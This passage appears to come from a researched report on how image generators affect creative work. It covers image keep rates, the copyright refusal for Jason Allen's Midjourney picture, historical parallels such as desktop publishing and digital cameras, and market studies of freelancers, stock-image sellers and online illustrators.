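People can also lose good candidates. In *Trace-Aware Workflows for Co-Creating Branded Content with Generative AI*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 people who run small businesses and make their own social media posts. Respondents moved between several apps and lost track of earlier versions. One found that changing a single word could alter a picture's whole mood, and added, "I can't tell if I'm getting closer." Weitzman's rule for when to stop searching assumes that the searcher can always go back to the best option found so far. That assumption fails when people can't find a picture they have already paid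 to generate.

### Have attempts per finished picture risen or fallen?

Better models should raise the keep rate, while cheaper ones invite more tries, the same tension as in Jahani and colleagues' formula for prompting effort. The counts that allow a keep rate are these:

| Record | Made | Kept | Keep rate | Made for each one kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney newcomers, early 2023 | 4 pictures per prompt | Enlarged on 25% of prompts | About 6% | 16 |
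| Kalshi, June 2025 | 300–400 clips | 15 | 3.75–5% | 20–27 |
| *SABRE* estimate, 2026 | 100 edited pictures | 40 | 40% | 2.5 |

This table can't show the trend because its rows cover different jobs, namely newcomers' experiments, a comic video and routine edits for a test set. "Kept" also means enlarged in the first row, usable in the second and accepted by reviewers in the third. The high rate for *SABRE* probably reflects a narrow task with clear criteria as much as a better model.

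The two Coca-Cola counts are the only ones from the same client for the same kind of film. They suggest that the number of attempts has risen, but they are weak evidence because it is unclear what Silverside counted in 2024. The total number of pictures made by OpenAI's users has also risen steeply, but there is no record of how many they kept. Attempts per finished picture may therefore have risen or fallen since 2022, and may well have fallen for simple jobs and risen for ambitious ones.

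Settling this question would require logs from the same group of people doing the same kind of work before and after a model changed, along with a record of which pictures they published. Midjourney, OpenAI and Google could produce something close to this from their own data, because they can see which files people download.

Published counts are probably too high to represent ordinary work, because somebody who gets a good picture on the second try has no reason to announce it. Accetturo's 300 to 400 generations support his argument that the job takes an experienced director, and Coca-Cola published its count of 70,000 clips while critics were accusing it of cutting corners. Advertisers can accurately report a large number from a project to show effort and a small one, such as the days taken, the prompting bill or the five specialists, to show low cost.

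Self-reported counts also tend to omit anything the maker doesn't consider an attempt. Coca-Cola's team generated still images and then animated them, so its count of 70,000 clips may leave out thousands of stills. Accetturo's count also leaves out the prompt drafts that language models wrote for him.

### Who owns a picture made with 624 prompts?

Jason Allen used at least 624 prompts, by his own account, to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* with Midjourney in 2022. The image won first place in its category at the Colorado State Fair. If each prompt returned four pictures, he chose from about 2,500.

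Allen applied to register the picture with the US Copyright Office in September 2022. The Office refused in December 2022 and twice more in 2023. As Munck Wilson's *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler* explains, part of the Office's reasoning was that Midjourney does not treat prompts as direct instructions.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (January 2025) concludes that, with current technology, prompts alone do not give users enough control to be the authors of the output, no matter how many times they revise the prompts. The Office compared repeated prompting to rolling dice again and wrote that "the final output reflects the user's acceptance of the AI system's interpretation" (quoted in Ballard Spahr, 2025). It also rejected what the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* calls "authorship by adoption", the idea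 that choosing an acceptable output is enough. Linklaters' *Copyrightability of AI Generated Materials and US Copyright Law* notes that time, expense and effort do not count either, because American copyright protects original expression.

The comparison with dice is close to the economists' model of creation as random draws, but the prompt logs fit that model only in part. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that people's revisions moved in a consistent direction, so users were not merely drawing again at random. Some of that movement was towards wording that suits the model, which supports the Office's view that the system determines how words become a picture. The Office's test is who controlled the expression, and a person can search skilfully without having that control.

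Allen argues that an AI system is a tool like a camera. According to Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough*, he relies on *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony*, a Supreme Court case on copyright in photographs. Photographers also take many frames and keep one, but the Copyright Office says that they, unlike AI users, still determine most of what is in the picture, even when chance plays some part.

People can copyright what they add to AI output themselves. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025) gives as examples a person's own work that remains visible in the output and creative arrangements of the material. If Kawa's book came before the Office, the 235 hours of retouching would probably support a claim to those changes, but another thousand Midjourney pictures would not strengthen it. A client who needs to stop competitors from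 copying an image therefore has a reason to pay for work on one good candidate rather than for more candidates.

The Office left open the possibility of changing its position if future systems give users more control. Generators that plan a layout and follow detailed instructions closely could strengthen the case for a change, because the user's words would determine more of the picture.

Allen sued in the federal court in Colorado in September 2024 and asked for judgment without a trial in August 2025 (IPWatchdog, *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work*, 2025). The government opposed his request in January 2026 and asked the court to uphold the Copyright Office's refusal (U.S. Copyright Office, *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026). In a separate case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the Supreme Court declined to review a ruling that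 an AI system can't be an author. Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) noted in May that this left open how much a person must contribute, which is the question in Allen's case. The law firm McBrayer expected a decision in Allen's case by the third quarter of 2026, but none had been reported by early December.

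## What earlier creative tools did to productivity and to skilled trades

Allen compares Midjourney with a camera to argue that he is the author of his picture. People also use this comparison to predict how image generators will affect work. Some earlier tools, such as reprogrammable chips, digital cameras and film-editing software, lowered the cost of another attempt for specialists, who kept doing the work. Others, such as photography and desktop publishing, let customers do without tradespeople they used to hire. These histories cover decades, long enough to see what happened to the workers and where the money went.

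### Chips that designers could rewrite

An engineer who needed a custom circuit in the 1990s could choose between two kinds of chip. A factory made application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs) to order, so each new version took weeks and cost a lot. An electrically programmable logic device (EPLD) was a standard part that the engineer could load with a new design at a desk. ASIC designers therefore had good reason to simulate a design thoroughly before ordering a chip, while EPLD designers could build a version and, if it failed, build another.

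Stefan Thomke of Harvard Business School studied how ASIC and EPLD designers worked, first at a Massachusetts technology firm and then through a questionnaire that hundreds of designers answered. On comparable projects, the ASIC designers spent 2.2 times as many person-months as the EPLD designers, who went through many prototypes. Thomke attributed more than 43 percent of the gap to differences in how the two groups experimented, according to *Get It Wrong the First Time, Says Harvard Professor* (1998), a press release from INFORMS, the society that published the study.

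If an EPLD project took 10 person-months, the ASIC version took 22. About five of the extra 12 came from the experimentation strategy, and the rest came from other differences between the two technologies. Building more prototypes saved effort overall. These results are weaker evidence than an experiment would give, because firms chose their own chips and may have used EPLDs for the jobs that suited them.

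Thomke also worked out when to stop simulating and start building prototypes. Simulation finds errors quickly at first and then more slowly, because the easy ones run out. Prototypes cost more to build but behave like the real product. A designer should switch when a day of simulation would find fewer errors than a day of testing prototypes.

Suppose a design has 90 errors that simulation can find, and each day of simulation finds a third of those that remain. The first six days find 30, 20, 13, 9, 6 and 4 errors. If a day of prototype testing finds five, the designer should switch to prototypes after the fifth day. If cheaper prototypes let the designer find ten a day, the switch should come after the third.

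Some of the designers switched at the wrong time, giving up on simulation because the allotted hours had run out or because the simulation and prototype teams were competing. People who make pictures face a similar choice between rough drafts and full-quality versions. Low-quality drafts from GPT Image 2.5 Flare are much cheaper than high-quality pictures but arrive only a few seconds sooner, so a designer whose time costs more than the pictures has little reason to keep using drafts for long.

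Chips are easier to judge than pictures, though. An engineer can usually find a specific fault in a failed chip, and the project can end once the chip works. Someone disappointed with a picture may not know what to change, and no test shows when it is finished. Thomke's study is therefore good evidence that revising in quick rounds helps, but it has little bearing on choosing among twenty acceptable candidates.

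### Did digital cameras save time or move it?

According to CreativePro's *More Print Than Not*, a one-megapixel camera cost $25,000 in the 1980s, while five-megapixel cameras often sold for under $200 when the article was published, a drop of more than 600-fold in the price per megapixel. The bigger change for working photographers was that an extra exposure no longer used up film.

The best-of-several formula from the section on economic theory gives a rough estimate of that change's effect. Suppose a 36-exposure roll costs $12 to buy and develop, or 33 cents a frame, and a photographer paid $60 an hour looks at each frame for two seconds. As in the earlier example, a picture one standard deviation better than average is worth $20 more, and the photographer's discernment is 0.5.

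| | Film | Digital |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one more frame | 33.3 cents | nothing |
| Cost of looking at it | 3.3 cents | 3.3 cents |
| Best number of frames | 13 | 107 |
| Time spent looking | 26 seconds | 3.6 minutes |
| Total cost | $4.77 | $3.57 |
| Gain after costs | $11.91 | $21.75 |

The photographer spends about a quarter less money but sorts for eight times as long, and ends up with a better picture. Part of the saving on film therefore goes toward the extra sorting that improves the picture. Film was about 90 percent of the cost of a frame, so removing it had a much larger effect than the price cut for generated pictures in the earlier example, where most of the cost was the reviewer's time.

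Generating video is now more like shooting on film, because generation is still most of the cost of a clip. A steep price cut should therefore increase the number of attempts far more for video than for still pictures. The camera example leaves out many of the limits on real photographers, such as fading light or a tired sitter. It could be tested against photographers' archives, since negatives and digital files from the years around the switch to digital would show how many frames they took per assignment.

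Footage counts give a rough idea of how many hours film-makers shoot for each hour they use. *Apocalypse Now* (1979), shot on film, had about 230 hours of footage for a picture of under two and a half hours, or roughly 95 to one. *Mad Max: Fury Road* (2015), shot digitally, had about 480 hours for a picture of about two hours, or 240 to one. Both shoots were famously extravagant, and two films can't show how much digital cameras added, but *Apocalypse Now* does show that very high ratios existed before them.

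Accetturo's ratio for the Kalshi advertisement was in the same range, between 80 and 107 to one, but it cost less to reach because he needed no crew, set or actors.

Somebody still has to watch the footage in real time, and watching 480 hours once takes 60 eight-hour days. A viewer can reject a still picture in a second or two but may need to watch all of an eight-second clip to see that a hand goes wrong at the end. At $60 an hour, eight seconds of viewing costs 13 cents, so each clip costs at least that much however cheap generation becomes, unless a program does the first sort.

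Film editors had to cut and tape a physical print, then undo the join to try another version. Editing software lets them keep several versions side by side and try another cut in seconds, but they still have to watch the scene again to judge it. An editor who uses the saved time to try more versions may finish no sooner. For the whole schedule to shrink in proportion to cutting time, the editor would have to judge faster too.

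### How typesetting left the type shop

Desktop publishing changed who prepared pages for print. Until the 1980s, a magazine page passed through several trades. A designer marked up the typescript with the typeface, size and line length. A typesetter keyed the words into a machine, adjusted the spacing and line breaks, and produced long strips of type on photographic paper. Someone then cut up the strips and pasted them onto a board, and a prepress specialist used the board to make film for the printing plates.

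*As the Ink Fades* (Brown, 2017) recounts how the International Typographical Union set high standards for typesetting for most of the twentieth century. By the end of the century, office workers were doing the work at their desks, and the union had lost its power because it failed to adapt.

The union had managed an earlier change better. In 1892 it signed a contract with the *New York Tribune* that gave it control of machine typesetting at the newspaper, according to a talk published on rud.is. Machines spread through newspaper plants over the next decade, and younger typesetters hurried to learn them. Workers still set some headlines and advertisements by hand. Thousands of older or more narrowly trained workers lost out, but the trade survived and the union kept control of the machines.

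Around 1990, at the industry's peak, more than 4,000 typesetting services in the United States worked for publishers, advertising agencies and designers, according to the trade site WhatTheyThink. These businesses lost their income from keying in text once word processors let authors hand over a computer file. Desktop publishing software then took over the spacing, line breaks and page assembly, and the industry disappeared.

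The software ran on ordinary office computers, especially Apple's Macintosh, which went on sale in 1984. It flowed text automatically into ready-made page grids and showed users on screen how the printed page would look, so they no longer had to cut strips of paper and line them up by hand.

Many of the new users had no training in design or the software. Secretaries and bookkeepers laid out their own pages in PageMaker and QuarkXPress, which saved the customer the typesetter's fee. Printers spent hundreds of unpaid hours repairing the files, as a man named Robison told Print+Promo's *A Profile in Print*. Many printers later hired their own design and prepress staff and began to charge for the repairs.

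Measuring productivity only by the customer's bill would have shown a large gain in those first years but missed the printer's unpaid work. The same can happen with generated pictures. A marketing department may make its own illustration in ten minutes but leave a designer with an hour of corrections that the department's records don't include.

Easier tools might also make writers careless. The Type Directors Club discusses Seybold's writing on computers in publishing. He welcomed the machines but foresaw the complaint that people who could record their thoughts easily would write in a more "slapdash" and poorly organised way. Fourie's worry that easy drafting makes people weaker judges is a recent version of the same complaint.

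### Who gained from desktop publishing

Desktop publishing left fewer jobs for typographers and more for graphic designers, according to Bessen (2015), in *Toil and Technology*. Designers had needed a prepress specialist to turn a layout into something a press could print, but desktop publishing let them do much of that work themselves. Graphic design was a fairly young occupation. *American Graphic Design in the 1990s* (2019) credits the phrase "graphic design" to W. A. Dwiggins, one of a group of American commercial artists who became freelance specialists in typography and printing, separate from press operators.

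Although the number of design jobs grew, Bessen reports that the median designer's wage stayed flat for 30 years, while the top 10 percent came to earn six-figure salaries or high hourly rates as freelancers. He blames training that was slow to adapt as work moved from print to the web and then to phones. Most schools went on teaching print, and employers had little reason to train people who might leave. Skills learned on one company's software were also of little use to the next employer. The best designers taught themselves and built reputations that employers could check.

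Whether a cheaper product creates or destroys jobs also depends on how much more of it people buy. Bessen gives two cases in which demand made up for the labour saved:

| | Labour saved | Growth in demand | Effect on jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers, US cities, 1988 to 2004 | Tellers per branch fell from 20 to 13 | 43% more branches | Roughly stable |
| Cloth weavers, nineteenth century | Power looms automated 98% of the labour in a yard of cloth | More than 50-fold, since jobs grew | Rose |

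Multiplying the tellers' figures gives about 93 percent of the original number of tellers, so the new branches replaced nearly all the lost jobs. If each yard of cloth needs one-fiftieth of the labour, output has to grow 50-fold to employ the same number of weavers.

Kawa's AI-assisted picture book took about a seventh as long as the hand-drawn one. If every illustrator saved that much time, publishers would have to commission almost seven times as many picture books to keep them all working the same hours. Demand for cloth could grow that fast because many people owned few clothes, but parents are unlikely to read their children seven times as many books at bedtime.

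### Easy tasks and expert tasks

Pay rose in some computerised jobs and fell in others, which demand alone doesn't explain. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) attribute the difference to which tasks the machine takes. A job is a bundle of tasks of varying difficulty, and a worker must be able to do every task the machine leaves. Someone who can do a hard task can also do the easier ones, but not the other way round, so who qualifies depends on the hardest remaining task.

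If a machine takes over a job's easy tasks, workers spend more of their time on things few people can do, so pay rises and fewer people qualify. If it takes over the hardest tasks, more people can do what is left, so the job attracts newcomers and pay falls. Autor and Thompson's main example is two kinds of clerk who both had plenty of routine work that computers could do.

| | Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | Stock and inventory clerks |
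|---|---|---|
| What computers mostly took | Easier tasks, such as basic bookkeeping | Harder tasks, such as checking prices against a government minimum |
| What remained | Solving problems and making decisions | Counting, stocking and weighing |
| Jobs, 1980 | 1.62 million | 0.54 million |
| Jobs, 2018 | 1.11 million | 1.48 million |
| Average hourly pay, 1980 (after inflation) | $13.07 | $14.30 |
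| Average hourly pay, 2018 | $18.17 | $12.43 |

Accounting clerks' pay rose 39 percent while almost a third of their jobs disappeared, but inventory clerks' pay fell 13 percent while their numbers nearly tripled. A forecast based only on how much of each job a computer could do would have been similar for both.

To test the idea, Autor and Thompson compared the US government's lists of job tasks from 1977 and 2018 for 303 occupations. They used a language model to match tasks that were worded differently but meant the same thing, so that the unmatched tasks were the ones each occupation had lost or gained. They scored every task by how rare the words in its description were, because specialists use words that outsiders seldom need, such as "luminance", which is almost a thousand times rarer than "color".

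This is a crude way to measure skill. It rates "mop" as fairly expert because the word is uncommon in school reading, and it underrates managers, whose tasks have vague descriptions such as "prepare plans". But occupations with higher scores pay more. The score alone accounts for 32 percent of the variation in pay between occupations in 1980 and 49 percent in 2018.

The next table gives the estimated effects of changes in an occupation's tasks over ten years, compared with other occupations.

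| Change over a decade | Hourly pay | Number of jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Average expertise rises by 0.1 standard deviations, same number of tasks | up 1.8% | down 5.1% |
| 10% more tasks, same average expertise | up 3.3% | up 14% |

When an occupation comes to require more expertise, its pay rises and its employment falls, while adding tasks raises both. Autor and Thompson interpret the first change as a fall in the supply of qualified workers and the second as a rise in demand for them. An occupation can therefore lose some of its tasks and still pay better if the remaining work requires more expertise.

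They also looked at routine tasks, which follow fixed rules and were the first that computers took over. These made up half of all listed tasks in 1977 and a third in 2018. Autor and Thompson calculated that removing every routine task would lower average expertise in 127 occupations and raise it in 173. Relative to other jobs, pay fell in the occupations with larger predicted losses of expertise and rose in those with larger predicted gains.

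The effects are real but modest. Changes in expertise account for only about 4 percent of the differences in pay growth left after allowing for the number of tasks and the broad type of occupation. The results for employment are less secure than those for pay. In the routine-task test, the predicted fall in jobs appeared only after Autor and Thompson removed four occupations that had shrunk drastically, including telephone operators. A job that disappears almost entirely doesn't fit a model in which some easy tasks always remain for people.

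### Testing the theory on typesetters, designers and miniature painters

Typesetting is a good test because we know the order in which computers took over its tasks. Keying in text was probably the less expert part of the job, since any trained typist could do it. Losing that task should have left typesetters with harder work, higher pay and fewer newcomers. The record of the typesetting services shows only that they lost the income from keying, not whether the typesetters who stayed earned more.

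When desktop publishing took over spacing and page assembly, typesetting became easier to enter, since a bookkeeper could now lay out a newsletter, but the typesetting businesses vanished. The theory predicts lower pay, easier entry and more people in the trade from the loss of these tasks. It was wrong about employment because it assumes that people in an occupation keep doing whatever work the machine leaves. After desktop publishing, so little was left that designers and secretaries did it as a small part of other jobs.

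Typesetters were therefore more like telephone operators than inventory clerks. More people set type, perhaps far more, but fewer made a living from it. Neither the number of typesetters nor the number of layout software users would show both changes.

Autor and Thompson found that proofreading came to require more expertise between 1977 and 2018 because it lost easy tasks, such as placing the proof and the original side by side on a reading board. Software could compare the two texts, but a person still had to know what was wrong.

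Portrait miniatures are an older case of a machine, here the camera, taking over the hardest task. People who wanted a small likeness of a relative used to pay a painter, who often worked in watercolour on ivory. After Louis Daguerre's photographic process became public in 1839, a sitter could get an accurate likeness in minutes, at a price many more families could soon afford. Capturing a likeness had been the painter's scarcest skill. People were still needed to pose sitters and add colour, and some miniaturists became photographers or coloured photographs by hand.

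As with typesetting, the old occupation, portrait painting, shrank while a larger one that was easier to enter, photography, grew beside it. Painters whose customers wanted something other than a likeness were less threatened, because a buyer who paid for a particular artist's style could not get it from a camera.

Desktop publishing added tasks to graphic designers' work. Autor and Thompson's estimates suggest that extra tasks should raise both jobs and pay, but that pay should be lower if the added tasks are easier than the rest of the job. Typesetting and preparing files in ready-made software may well have been easier than designing, which would fit Bessen's description of a growing number of designers with flat median pay.

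Bessen's own explanation is that schools and employers were slow to teach new skills. If so, the median designer's pay should catch up once those skills stabilize, as factory wages did after decades of stagnation in the Industrial Revolution. If instead the work became easier to enter, better training would only bring in more competitors. Comparing the training and pay of designers who entered before and after the mid-1980s would help distinguish the two explanations.

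### Cheap releases in music, books and film

Digital technology also made it cheaper to record, promote and distribute music. *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products* (Aguiar and Waldfogel, 2018) reports that worldwide revenue from recorded music fell 70 percent after 1999, but the number of new releases tripled between 2000 and 2008. Many of these releases came from artists whom a large record label would probably have turned down.

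Some of those releases succeeded. Waldfogel (2015), in *Digitization and the Quality of New Media Products*, found that more albums became commercial successes without much airplay on traditional radio, and that small independent labels accounted for a growing share of the successes. Sales also became less concentrated in the top albums. This suggests that labels had not been good at spotting hits in advance, since some records of the kind they used to reject sold well.

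The value of the extra releases depends on that inability to predict. Suppose nine musicians each have one song, with quality from 1 to 9, and labels can afford to release three. Then costs fall and all nine songs come out.

| | Labels know the quality in advance | Labels have no idea |
|---|---|---|
| Released at first | The songs rated 9, 8 and 7 | Any three |
| Average quality of the three | 8 | 5 |
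| Average of the best three after all nine come out | 8 | 8 |
| Gain in the best three | none | 3 points |

If record labels could predict perfectly which songs would succeed, they would already have released the best ones, and the songs added by cheap entry would serve only listeners with unusual tastes. Real labels predict better than chance but imperfectly, so they leave some good songs unreleased, and cheap entry brings those out.

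Aguiar and Waldfogel measured the difference with song sales from 17 countries in 2011. They inferred how much listeners valued each song from its sales, and forecast its appeal from what an investor might have known beforehand, such as the record label. Then they calculated what American listeners would lose if only a third of the recent songs existed, keeping either the third that turned out best, as labels with perfect foresight would have done, or the third with the best forecasts.

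Tripling the choice of music added nearly 20 times as much *consumer surplus* (the value listeners get beyond what they pay) when the starting third was the music forecast to do best as when it was the music that turned out best. Including producers' gains and costs, the difference was more than tenfold. Aguiar and Waldfogel treat the calculation as an illustration because their data did not allow a richer model of demand, but the ratio barely changed when they varied the model they used.

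The ratio depends heavily on how well labels can predict success. A talent scout who has heard the song and met the band may predict more accurately than a statistical forecast, and in that case the true ratio is smaller. Aguiar and Waldfogel acknowledge that nobody knows exactly how accurate the industry's predictions are. But only about one new film in ten succeeds commercially, and the figures for books and music are similar, which suggests that publishers and studios would also miss good work when entry is expensive.

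This is the theory of repeated draws applied to a whole market. In music, many people shared the judging. Thousands of listeners, reviewers and playlist makers each tried a few songs, and the good ones spread by recommendation, so a label that released ten records did not have to work out which one was best. By contrast, a designer with 100 pictures for a client has to judge them alone, or show the client a few and risk leaving out the best.

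An advertiser can come closer to the music market by publishing many versions of a picture and measuring which one people click on. The audience then does the work of evaluation, and has to look at the bad versions too. This works only with enough viewers to measure which version does better, and a picture-book illustrator with one publisher doesn't have them.

The new songs also came from different people with different ideas. Pictures from one generator resemble each other, especially if it is a few-step model, so a hundred of them contain fewer surprises than a hundred songs by a hundred bands. Listeners got most of the gain in music. Industry revenue collapsed while the choice of songs improved, and a musician could become better known and still earn less.

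### Tools that propose and choose

Cameras and layout programs mostly carried out decisions that people had already made. The photographer picked the subject and the moment, and a secretary laying out a page decided where the headline went. Ready-made page grids settled a few of those choices in advance. An image generator goes much further, because it fills in everything the prompt leaves out, including lighting, pose, background and facial expression.

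That makes it harder to say which tasks the generator removes. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, apply their theory to AI and expect it to make some occupations harder to enter and others easier. Drawing may be the most expert part of an illustrator's job, in which case automating it should open the job to more people and lower pay. An art director mostly decides what a campaign should look like, and rough sketches are supporting work, so automating them should leave more time for the expert part.

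The illustrator's case is more complicated because, according to Kawa's records, Midjourney did nearly all the main illustration but Kawa still had to correct the pictures by hand, mostly to match the style and continuity from page to page. As long as those corrections need someone who can draw, the trade stays hard to enter, even though the generator saves many hours of work. If later models keep characters consistent on their own, people who can't draw will be able to finish a book, and the theory would then predict many more illustrators at lower pay.

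Unlike film cameras, programs also do some of the choosing, as the automatic filter does in the *SABRE* estimate. Typesetters lost their trade once so little work remained that other people could absorb it, and the same could happen to people who mainly sort candidates.

Autor and Thompson's data end in 2018, before any of these generators existed, and their estimates average over four decades. The typesetting trade lasted about a century after the first machines arrived. Image models change much faster, and OpenAI released three versions of GPT Image within seven months of 2026.

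If Bessen is right that employers don't pay for skills that may soon be obsolete, knowing how one model behaves should earn people little, and most of the gains should go to those with a reputation. In Jahani and colleagues' experiment, prompts written for DALL-E 3 helped little on DALL-E 2, which is some evidence that such skill is specific to a model.

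## Market data on creative work since 2022

Since image generators reached the public in 2022, researchers have tracked job posts, freelancers' earnings, picture and book sales, and official employment figures. Most use *difference in differences*, a method that here compares changes in work AI can do with changes in similar work it can't.

Suppose a platform has 1,000 posts a month for picture work and 1,000 for work that AI can't do. After image generators arrive, picture posts fall to 900 and the others rise to 1,100. Picture posts have fallen by 10 percent, or by 18 percent relative to the other posts (900 ÷ 1,100 = 0.82). The 18 percent figure assumes that both kinds would have changed by the same percentage without AI. It overstates the loss if clients put the money they save on pictures into the other kind of work.

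### Freelance jobs

In *Who is AI replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) studied about 1.4 million job posts on a leading freelance platform from July 2021 to July 2023. They found that posts for image creation fell 17 percent after image generators came out. Posts for writing and coding fell 21 percent, relative to jobs that need more manual work, within eight months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

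*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) uses the work histories of about 81,000 freelancers on Upwork, a site where businesses hire for short remote projects, from January 2022 to April 2023. After DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out, freelancers in design, image and art services got 2.1 percent fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2 percent less than those in less affected occupations. The average freelancer in the data made about $200 a month on the site, so 5.2 percent is about $10.

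Part of the gap between 17 percent and 2.1 percent may exist because Hui and colleagues could see only freelancers who still had an active profile in April 2023. Their data left out anyone who had given up and closed an account, so the true loss was probably larger than they measured.

Another study, *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023), found no effect on image work. It used posts, bids and payments from September 2021 to August 2023 and sorted jobs into small markets by the skills clients requested. According to *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026), a study of Kenyan freelancers, those data also came from Upwork, and the researchers thought image tools were still too narrow to matter. Two teams got different results from the same platform over much the same period, so the early effect on image work was either small or sensitive to how researchers sort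 the jobs.

*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compares Upwork job posts with a sample of more than 36,000 ChatGPT conversations.

| Type of work | Share of Upwork posts, first half of 2025 | Share, first half of 2026 | Share of ChatGPT conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video and animation | 8.60% | 9.98% | 1.02% |
| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 10.61% | 10.47% | 2.30% |
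| Art and illustration | 1.24% | 1.10% | 5.91% |
| Content writing | 1.84% | 1.27% | 14.45% |

In one year, illustration's share fell by about 11 percent and content writing's by 31 percent, while graphic design's barely changed and video's grew by 16 percent. Clients seem to have kept hiring for finished, edited products and cut back where a chatbot can produce something usable.

The table shows each type of work's share of jobs, not the number of jobs. Posts for mobile apps grew so fast that their share rose by 2.3 percentage points, so another type of work could lose share without losing jobs. The comparison also leaves out people who make pictures in Midjourney or clips in a video generator. Chin and colleagues work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both have an interest in showing that AI and freelancers can prosper together.

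From 2023 to 2025, 43 of the 63 types of work compared fit a simple pattern of substitution, in which work that people often do with ChatGPT lost share on Upwork and other work gained it. Posts that involve AI, including requests to fix what AI produced, offered budgets about 52 percent larger than other posts of the same type in the same month. These projects often combine several kinds of work, and bigger projects take longer, so the larger budgets do not amount to a 52 percent pay rise.

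Prices at the bottom of the market may have fallen. Bangladeshi freelancers interviewed for *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) described logos selling for less than $5, which was once the lowest price. They blamed new sellers and ready-made templates as well as AI, and interviews can't establish how much each contributed.

### Did experience protect anyone?

Hui and colleagues compared freelancers by past jobs, past earnings, ratings, hourly rate and the skill their earlier jobs required. None of these protected them from losses. The best freelancers may have lost more, possibly because AI narrows the gap between strong and weak workers. Autor and Thompson would expect this pattern when a machine takes over the expert part of a job.

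Stephany (2026) puts more weight on the type of job in *The more commodified your job, the more likely AI can do it*, arguing that standardised freelance work is the easiest to replace and that people with complex expertise can adapt. Both views can be right if the top sellers on a freelance site mostly sold standard jobs but did them faster and better than others.

Demirci and colleagues report that the writing and coding jobs left on the platform were more complex and better paid. Average pay can rise because low-paid jobs disappear, even if no expert gets a raise. Suppose a site has ten jobs at $20 and ten at $200, an average of $110. If half the $20 jobs disappear, the average rises to $140, although every remaining job pays what it did before and the freelancers who did the $20 jobs now compete for the rest.

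### A picture market with its own comparison group

The most informative data come from a large stock-image site. In December 2022 it began accepting AI images if sellers labelled them, but it excluded them from editorial images and images of real brands because of copyright concerns. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) uses this difference to compare, over the same months on the site, about 1,450 search terms such as "tennis ball" with 395 brand names such as Starbucks.

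They have since revised their estimates, and Ryan Institute's *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (2026) gives the newer figures.

| Change relative to the branded markets | May 2025 estimate | May 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| New pictures | +78% | +136% |
| Active sellers | +88% | +47% |
| Active sellers not using AI | −23% | −29% |
| All sales | +39% | +82% |
| Sales of non-AI pictures | a substantial fall | −28% |

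The estimates changed a lot between revisions, so the exact size of the effects is uncertain, but their direction stayed the same. Buyers had more to choose from and bought more, while sellers who didn't use AI sold less, and many left the market.

All pictures on the site cost the same, and a seller gets a third of the net price each time a buyer uses one, so income roughly follows sales. Judging by the 2026 figures, the number of pictures grew faster than sales, and sales per new picture fell by about 23 percent (1.82 ÷ 2.36 = 0.77). Among sellers who didn't use AI, total sales and the number of sellers fell by almost the same proportion, so the remaining sellers averaged about as many sales each as the whole group had before.

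In Waikar (2025), *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*, Goldberg says that the weaker sellers probably left and the good ones stayed. If so, those who stayed had been selling more than average, and each probably lost sales.

The losses were uneven, with niche subjects changing most. In some niches, nearly all new pictures came from AI. More human sellers remained in pictures of people, perhaps because a seller needs a legal release for a recognisable person, which is harder to arrange for a generated face. The 2026 analysis also found that AI pictures clustered around similar content, while human sellers moved into niches.

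Sellers pushed out of ordinary subjects may have started photographing brands instead, which would raise output in the comparison group and exaggerate the fall elsewhere. Another possible source of distortion is that Goldberg and Lam know only whether a picture has ever sold, not how often. They consider this a fair substitute for sales counts because buyers want pictures that nobody else has used, and 73 percent of pictures have never sold.

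### Illustrators who post their work online

On October 3, 2022, Anlatan added an image generator to its NovelAI service that was unusually good at anime and manga art and cost as little as $10 a month. By November, AI had made 22 percent of new illustrations on Pixiv, a Japanese site for this kind of art, but only 4 percent of new comics, because comics need a character to look the same in every panel.

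Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, compared illustrators with comic artists and found that illustrators who didn't use AI uploaded 10.1 percent fewer posts after the launch. The drop was larger among those who linked to a shop or paid subscription (14.3 percent) and among the most productive 1 percent. Some comic artists faced AI competition too, so the true drop may be slightly larger than estimated.

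Anger or fear, as well as competition, could reduce uploads, so Kim and colleagues looked at which characters people drew. Uploads fell most among illustrators whose main subject, such as Pokémon, had attracted the most AI pictures. The most exposed illustrators also began avoiding the tags that AI pictures used and drawing characters from more series. General fear of AI would explain this pattern less easily than competition would.

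Fewer than 0.5 percent of the artists already on Pixiv took up AI as a main tool, so most of the AI pictures came from new users rather than from illustrators who had become faster.

A larger estimate comes from DeviantArt, another art-sharing site. Lin's *Hiding From Generative AI* found that digital artists published 21 percent fewer works than craft artists after the site added an image generator in November 2022. On the same day, DeviantArt began including members' art in AI training data by default. Some artists may have stopped posting to keep their work out of the data, so the 21 percent can't be read as lost demand.

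In *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art*, Zhou and Lee studied artists who adopted AI, using over 4 million works by more than 50,000 people. Adopters produced more, and their most original subjects became more original, while their average subject became less original. The theory of repeated draws predicts this pattern when people generate many works and keep few. However, the artists chose whether to adopt AI, and those who did may already have been about to become more active.

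### Three times as many books

Books are further from image generation, but researchers can count them and their readers. The number of e-books released on Amazon each month rose from about 120,000 in late 2022 to about 300,000 in late 2025, according to NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*. In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) measured readership for a sample of 333,000 titles by counting the readers who rated each one.

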